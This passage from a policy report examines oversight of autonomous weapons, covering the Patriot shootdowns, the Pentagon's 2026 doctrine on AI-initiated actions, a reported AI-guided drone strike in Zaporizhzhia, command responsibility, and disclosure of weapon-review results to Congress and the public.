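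Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a rate of about one in 20,500. Testers would have needed about 61,500 friendly flights without an error to show beforehand, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate would be lower. The rate is much worse relative to the number of real targets, because the batteries shot down two friendly aircraft while engaging nine enemy missiles. A reviewer who saw only the rate per flight might have accepted a system that a commander facing few missiles would have controlled more tightly.

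The American autonomy directive did not exist in 2003, and even under its present text, a supervised Patriot battery defending itself or a nearby base against incoming missiles would normally be exempt from senior review. The ordinary testing rules would still apply, but more testing might not have helped with one of the main faults, which was already known. Identification equipment had performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix.

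The Board recommended better identification and data-sharing, and more operator oversight of the system's major actions. It also cautioned that investigators often had too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong. The shootdowns are still good evidence that a weapon can do its intended task well and yet fail because of where a force uses it and the procedures the force follows.

### AI that starts actions under human monitoring

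In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack. Under the revised doctrine, humans would have less direct control over some future systems. According to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, a new chapter describes a future move from current systems, "in which a human initiates actions", to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

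Moving from approving each attack to only monitoring the system would reverse what happens when the officer does nothing. If the officer is distracted, a system that needs approval does not attack, but a system that is only monitored goes ahead. It also goes ahead with any attack it starts while the officer is still checking an earlier one.

The story does not specify which actions AI might start, which matters because turning a camera towards a road is very different from launching a missile. The doctrine does not replace the senior review, and software that selected and attacked targets would probably still need it.

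It does warn against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not provide them. An appendix makes commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use. A commander could therefore be responsible for the timing of an attack that software started. That is reasonable if the commander has set a period for attacks, such as the munition's 30 minutes, but less so if the commander has only agreed to switch the system on.

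A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision resulted from several years of work that drew on exercises and wargames, and that it puts more emphasis on reducing civilian harm. Outsiders cannot check how the revised doctrine connects that aim to AI, because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the drone's operators had programmed it to fly to that station. If this account is right, the drone's software chose the exact target by itself once it was close, most likely propane tanks, but the drone crashed into a wall on the way and exploded.

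The evidence comes mainly from Ukrainian officials, investigators and drone experts. According to Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), the drones had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six that included this one sent no radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside drones that had struck the city. The computer's contents were not encrypted, and officials said its code showed which kinds of target the drone could recognise.

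The Times account is plausible and detailed, but not proven. The code is the most important evidence, because a drone that flies to preset coordinates also needs no antenna, but only the Ukrainian side has described it. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Outlook India (2026) noted that Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone chose its own target. Other reports, such as Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), relay the Times account without independent confirmation.

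The drone was Russian, so the American and British reviews and NATO's principles did not apply to it, and the strike is not evidence that any of them failed. The strike can still serve as a test case for what they would examine.

Under the American definitions, the drone might not have needed senior review. Its operators chose one station, and a programme office could argue that the tanks there were a "specific target group", making the drone semi-autonomous. If the drone could also attack similar tanks on the way, it would be autonomous and, as an attack weapon, would need the review. In either case, the directive requires realistic trials among buildings, which could well have exposed a tendency to hit walls. The senior review would also have examined the risk to people near the target. The software may have recognised the tanks perfectly, so neither the trials nor the review would necessarily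 have found a problem with its choice of tanks.

A weapon review would not have covered the choice of the station either. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming at civilian objects such as petrol pumps and propane tanks while testing these drones. If so, people made the most serious decision before launch, and a more reliable drone would have carried it out more effectively. Preventing that attack depended on targeting procedure, the law of war and commanders willing to obey it.

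### Whether command responsibility fills the gap

Defenders of the existing law answer that a person is always responsible for an attack. A commander chooses the weapon, the place and the time, and cannot blame the munition for the result. This responsibility applies to exempt weapons and to situations that no reviewer imagined. It can also prevent harm, because an officer who expects to be held responsible for destroying a weather radar has a reason to ask about civilian radars before launch.

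The Cove's discussion of AI-assisted targeting bases command responsibility on Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, which require commanders to prevent and punish violations by their subordinates. A munition is not a subordinate, so when it attacks the wrong target, the more direct question is whether the officer who launched it took proper precautions.

According to Small Wars Journal's summary, the White House's June 2026 memorandum also makes commanders personally accountable for obligations concerning censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance. These obligations do not cover a weapon's choice of target.

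*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that command responsibility is not enough. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, but in Zaporizhzhia the operators had selected a category of target rather than a particular victim. When jamming cuts the operators' link to the drone, only decisions made before launch can count against them, and investigators may never learn what the drone detected. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. He wants a treaty that imposes enforceable duties on states and makes the companies that build such weapons liable.

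His argument is strongest for criminal trials. An army can discipline or remove a careless officer without proving that the officer intended the deaths, and a state can be responsible for its forces' conduct even if no individual is guilty. In Zaporizhzhia, the operators reportedly chose the station themselves, so investigators can examine that decision regardless of what the software did next.

The Patriot cases are harder for defenders of command responsibility. According to Central Command, the battery that killed the Tornado's crew had followed its procedures and nobody had been negligent. Punishing the Patriot crew would have left the identification system, the displays and the training unchanged. Responsibility helps to control an attack only if the responsible person has the information and time to choose differently.

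The Cove finds that published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for a commander who has 90 seconds to approve a target that AI has recommended. It proposes routines for units to try. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, the software's confidence score, the model's identity and any doubts about the data, and the commander acknowledges each item. In another, a second officer must agree to strikes above a set level of risk.

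A brigade could adapt these routines to the munition by having the operator also read out the conditions of its approval, such as use only in open desert. A commander who had just acknowledged that condition would find it hard to justify a launch over a town. Without such a routine, the commander might never learn of the condition, and an inquiry would have to ask why nobody had passed it on.

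## Records and public disclosure of review results

An inquiry into the strike on the weather radar would begin with the munition's file. Investigators would want to know whether the approval covered only open desert, and whether testers had ever flown the munition near such a radar. They could find out only if someone had recorded both facts and they were allowed to read the records.

A government can keep a record of a review, let an internal auditor read it, report the result to the legislature, or publish it. Doing one does not commit it to the others. For example, a munition's test report might be kept in the programme's files, where an inspector from another part of the ministry could compare it with the approval. A committee of legislators might learn only when officials approved the munition, and the public might learn nothing. An auditor's check may be enough for a minister, but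 citizens and allies then have to trust the auditor.

### Who can read the records

The Department of Defense directive requires three officials to "verify" every item on its approval lists, but it does not require them to record their reasons or the evidence they relied on. The officials presumably sign something, but a later auditor might find only their signatures and no explanation of why, for example, two errors in 100 flights were acceptable.

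The table shows who receives each record as a matter of routine. Legislators can also ask for more.

| Record | Readers inside government | Legislature | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US decision that a weapon is exempt | The programme and purchasing officials | Nothing | Nothing |
| US senior approval or refusal | The reviewing officials and their working group | An entry in a yearly list | Nothing |
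| US waiver | The deputy secretary and the official who asked for it | A notice within 30 days and an entry in the yearly list | Nothing |
| US legal review | Service lawyers and the general counsel's office | Its status, in the yearly list | Nothing |
| US data on a weapon in service | The service that owns it, under the chief tester's standards | Nothing under the directive | Nothing |
| UK legal review | Government lawyers and the project | Nothing | Nothing |
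| UK assurance documents for a project | The team, its approver and the risk owners | Nothing | Nothing |
| UK yearly statements on AI ethics | The second permanent under secretary | Nothing separate | A summary, published in 2025 |

The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, has general powers to audit the department, but the directive gives that office no task in the senior review. Under the directive's only provision on public communication, the department's head of public affairs approves guidance on discussing these weapons. The provision does not mention releasing review results.

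Both countries have freedom-of-information laws that let the government withhold defence secrets and legal advice. Military Times reported in 2026 that the Pentagon was scrapping its public reports on weapons testing, which may remove another American source of evidence.

### The public record of American reviews

The clearest and oldest official statement about completed reviews is the spokesperson's remark to Breaking Defense in March 2019 that no weapon had been required to undergo one. The Congressional Research Service, which studies policy for Congress, wrote in a November 2022 primer quoted by Human Rights Watch that no weapon was known to have gone through the review because the United States was not known to be developing such weapons. This was an inference from public information, so it would have missed a secret programme.

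The official who briefed campaigners in January 2023 declined to discuss individual weapons but said the department was "constantly having conversations about weapon systems" to see whether they needed review. The services had evidently been asking the question, though the answer may always have been no. The public does not know who the official was because the briefing took place under the Chatham House rule, which lets listeners repeat what they heard but not identify the speaker. Breaking Defense again sent its own questions to the Pentagon but had received no reply by publication.

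The Congressional Research Service's wording has become more guarded since then. In May 2023, its *Defense Primer* (2023) stated that the United States "does not currently have" lethal autonomous weapons. By January 2025, the *Defense Primer* (2025) said only that the country was "not known to" have them. The current *Defense Primer* (2026), dated 26 March 2026, says that senior officials "have not publicly confirmed" whether the United States is developing or has developed such weapons. It also omits the earlier statement that no weapon was known to have gone through the review.

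These changes are weak evidence that anything new happened inside the Pentagon, because a cautious editor could have made all of them without learning of any new weapon. But they do mean that the 2019 statement should not be cited as current. The department has had seven years since then to review a weapon and has not said publicly whether it did.

### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress has responded with a reporting requirement in each of three consecutive annual defence acts. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 251 of the fiscal year 2024 act requires reporting of changes to Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The 2025 act added yearly lists of weapons, in a section titled *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*. The 2026 act added a requirement to report waivers under the directive, in a section titled *Notification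 of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*.

| Defence act | When the Pentagon must report | What it must report |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2024, section 251 | Within 30 days of changing the directive | What changed and why |
| Fiscal year 2025, section 1066 | By 31 December each year from 2025 to 2029 | Weapons approved, waived, under review and not approved, with dates for approvals and waivers |
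| Fiscal year 2026, section 1061 | Within 30 days of granting a waiver | The reason, the weapon and how long the waiver should last |

All the reports go to the congressional defence committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers.

The first yearly report could have settled the historical question. It had to cover "all relevant time periods, as determined by the Secretary", which could reach back to the first directive in 2012. The report was due on 31 December 2025, but no copy is publicly known. The department may have sent one that the committees have not released. The U.S. Congress required the reports to be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, but unclassified reports are not automatically public. The department could also put the number of weapons in the main text and their names in the annex.

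The lists have gaps even for readers with full access. The law's title mentions deployment, but none of the four lists has to show where a weapon is or how many units have it. The list of approvals covers weapons approved "for use", which most naturally means the approval before fielding. A weapon approved only for development might not appear on it, and whether that weapon counts as "undergoing review" during the years of engineering work is debatable. Exempt weapons do not appear on any list, so the committees cannot use the lists to check whether a service has exempted a weapon it should have submitted.

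Section 1066 also does not define "lethal" autonomous weapons. The directive refers to autonomous weapon systems, including operator-supervised ones, but the research service's primer contrasts lethal autonomous weapons with human-supervised ones. If the Pentagon followed the primer's usage, it could leave out a supervised weapon that had gone through senior review because it was meant for attack rather than defence. It could also argue that the radar-hunting munition is not "lethal" because it is aimed at equipment, although its warhead would probably kill the radar's crew. Congress could close both gaps by asking the Pentagon to list every weapon reviewed under the directive.

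The waiver law goes further than the directive in one respect. The directive does not limit how long a waiver lasts, but the department must now tell the committees how long it expects the waiver to last, though the law does not hold it to that estimate. The notice also does not have to arrive before the weapon is used. If the deputy secretary waived the review for 200 munitions and a brigade fired ten a day, it would run out after 20 days, ten days before the notice was due.

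In the same act, the U.S. Congress amended the yearly lists, which must now include any lethal autonomous weapon that failed a legal review and any for which the department waived one. The amendment does not create a power to waive legal reviews, but if officials waived one in the belief that they could, the committees should find out.

When the Pentagon finishes rewriting the directive, section 251 will require it to describe and explain the changes to the committees within 30 days, even if it does not publish the new text. The other two laws also apply to any successor to the directive, so a new name or number would not end the reports. However, these laws require reports about reviews, not the reviews themselves. If the new directive abolished the senior review, the department could comply with section 1066 by sending Congress empty lists. This is one reason the Senate committee's proposal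 to put the review into law matters for disclosure as well as control.

Britain has no law like these. Members of Parliament can question ministers, and committees can ask for documents, but the ministry does not have to tell Parliament when it finishes a weapon review or what the review found.

### What other governments disclose

Governments have been more willing to describe how they review weapons than to release the results. The Netherlands and Switzerland jointly submitted a paper on review mechanisms to the United Nations talks in Geneva in 2017, and Australia submitted one on its legal review process in 2018. Sweden's procedure is set out in a government ordinance, and Norway's is in a 2003 defence ministry directive. The British defence ministry published an account of its procedure in 2016. Germany also has a formal procedure within its defence ministry.

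China and Russia are parties to Additional Protocol I and so have the same duty under Article 36 to review new weapons, but neither has published a procedure in comparable detail. Israel has not joined the protocol, so Article 36 does not bind it. None of these states is known to have published a completed review of an autonomous weapon.

The United States has published legal reviews of simpler weapons. In 1997 *The Army Lawyer*, the journal of the Army's legal corps, printed the review of a combat shotgun, including the legal reasoning. Publishing it revealed little, because enemies already knew how shotguns worked. But it does show that a government can release a weapon review without preventing its lawyers from advising on later ones.

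The 2019 report from the Geneva talks said that states could benefit from voluntarily sharing good practice on legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. A state could share its practice thoroughly by explaining who reviews a weapon and when, without disclosing how many weapons its lawyers had rejected.

### The case for secrecy

The best argument for keeping reviews secret is that a good review lists the weapon's weaknesses. Suppose the munition's file records that the classifier confuses one model of weather radar with an enemy radar. An enemy who read this could place weather radars as decoys, or change its own radars to transmit in a way that the munition ignores. More thorough testing would make the report more useful to the enemy.

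Even the conditions of an approval can be sensitive. If the Pentagon announced that it had approved the munition only for open desert, an enemy would have a reason to move its radars into towns. Publication would then put civilians at greater risk, although its advocates want to reduce that risk.

Governments also want their lawyers to be frank. A lawyer who expects an opinion to become public may leave out doubts or raise them only in conversation, which would give the officials who decide a less useful file. This is a stronger reason to withhold the lawyer's reasoning than the result. A ministry could say that its lawyers had found a weapon lawful subject to conditions, without releasing their discussion of how a court might disagree.

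The Pentagon already shares some reviews internally. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons instructs the department's organisations to share completed legal reviews with each other. ExecutiveGov adds that approvers must use test results and other documents from another service or agency that has already cleared the same equipment. The memo is meant to save time, and everyone involved works for the same government, but it implies that a finished review can be useful to people outside the original programme.

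The memo requires officials to sign an explanation when they refuse a request, but the published accounts do not mention a similar explanation for approvals. An auditor could therefore find it harder to learn why officials approved a request than why they refused one. If an approved weapon later hit a weather radar, the auditor would need the reasons for its approval.

Another argument for silence is that it keeps an enemy guessing about which weapons exist. This has some force, but the department has not stayed silent consistently. The spokesperson in 2019 and the official who spoke to Bloomberg in June 2026 both described what American forces did not have or did not do. If officials comment when the answer is reassuring and decline when it is not, an enemy can learn from their refusals too. The department would reveal less by accident if it followed a fixed rule about what to publish.

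Human Rights Watch asks for transparent reviews so that outsiders can monitor how the policy works. Much of the information they would need would not reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, so security concerns don't justify keeping everything secret.

### Counts, summaries and auditors

The smallest useful disclosure would be a count of review results. For example, the Pentagon could announce that in one year officials reviewed five weapons, approved four and refused one, and that a sixth received a waiver instead of a review. This would show the public that the process exists and can end in a refusal, while giving an enemy very little it could use.

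Counts reveal more when the numbers are small. If officials approved one weapon in a year and the budget showed money for one new autonomous munition, anyone could match the two. The department could avoid this by publishing a single total for several years, such as 2012 to 2025.

Counts are also weak evidence of how strict a review is. If officials refused nothing in ten years, they might be approving whatever they receive, or the services might be holding back weak proposals because the directive requires them to support only weapons that meet its standards.

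A redacted summary could show more about quality. For the munition, it might state that officials set a maximum error rate before the trials, that the trials took place in the conditions in which the force planned to use the munition, and that the munition met the limit with 95 percent confidence. It would leave out the conditions, the rate and the types of radar. Readers could not work out from this how to fool the munition, but they would know that officials had set a threshold, which the directive does not require. The weakness is that the programme's own department would write the summary and choose what to redact.

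An auditor with a security clearance can check such claims against the file. GAO's October 2026 survey of ten AI projects suggests how this could work. GAO published the officials' answers in combined form, so readers learned about weaknesses in the process without learning which project had which problem. According to KJZZ, most of the officials had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the department's tenets. GAO recommended that the Pentagon clarify the responsibilities and meeting schedule of the office that oversees the work, and address its staff shortage.

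GAO could also read every completed senior review file and report how many contained a numerical threshold, how many had trials in the approved conditions, and how often officials approved a weapon against the advice of the department's testers. This would be much better evidence than a survey of officials, because the auditors would read the decisions themselves. It would work only if the department had kept a record of its reasons. If there were only one or two files, the combined results could reveal details of individual reviews, so the auditors could brief Congress first and publish their findings once there were more reviews.

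Of these options, a multi-year count combined with an audit is the best. The count costs almost nothing, and an auditor can check the quality of the files without showing them to anyone who lacks clearance. A summary of each weapon would be worth adding where an auditor had confirmed the summary's accuracy.

### The proposed incident repository

All these disclosures concern what officials knew when they approved a weapon. Evidence from its use could show whether they were right. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would create a "centralized incident reporting repository", according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). Liang reported that the repository would track system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. NOTUS reported that the bill would also require the department to share details of its AI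 safety testing with Congress.

Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* describes a House draft that would let both Pentagon staff and contractors report AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Incidents would include an AI system causing unintended harm or operating "outside approved guardrails". Vulnerabilities would include weaknesses that create safety risks, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

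The two proposals could treat the munition over the town differently. If it happened to hit an enemy radar and miss the weather radar, there would be no failure to report, and the Senate's categories might not cover the launch. Under the House draft, the launch itself could count as an incident if the limit to open desert was an "approved guardrail". Reporting it would be valuable because the brigade might repeat a launch that had worked. However, the House draft covers only AI, so it might not cover a munition that matches signals against a stored library.

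Neither proposal can record an error that nobody notices. In the earlier example of operators with a map, 20 of the 1,000 attacks were on civilian transmitters, and the operators stopped 15 of them. They also stopped 98 attacks on enemy radars. The repository might receive 113 reports of aborted attacks, which someone would have to sort into real near misses and false alarms. The five strikes on civilian transmitters might never appear in it, because the screen showed them as destroyed enemy radars. An analyst who saw 15 near misses and no mistaken strikes would conclude that the operators had stopped every attack on a civilian transmitter.

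To find the other five, analysts would need the point of impact of every attack, including those that no one reported. They would also need the total number of attacks, since 15 near misses in 1,000 attacks is a much lower rate than 15 in 50. A repository that collected only reports of problems would not provide either set of data.

Better records from the weapons themselves would help. Senator Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), calls for records of targeting data, the system's decision logic and its operators' actions, detailed enough to be useful after an engagement. A munition that explodes on its target destroys any record it carries, so it would have to transmit the data before impact. If jamming blocks the link, the record may end several minutes before the strike. The bill asks for these records only as far as practicable,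 and for these munitions that limit would often apply in the attacks investigators most wanted to understand.

People may also report less if they expect punishment. Civil aviation deals with this by letting pilots report mistakes in confidence. In the United States, NASA collects the reports, removes identifying details and publishes them. The Pentagon could set up a similar system for operators and publish yearly totals by type of failure, while keeping the technical details of each fault classified. Commanders would still have to investigate possible violations of the law of war separately, because confidentiality should not protect someone who deliberately attacked civilians.

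The repository still needs a new law, but the yearly lists are already required. The next ones are due on 31 December 2026, three days before the new Congress convenes. Democrats, who will then lead the defence committees, have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, according to Legal 500. They could ask the department to release the unclassified part of both reports. That would give the public the first official account since 2019 of whether any weapon has been through the senior review.
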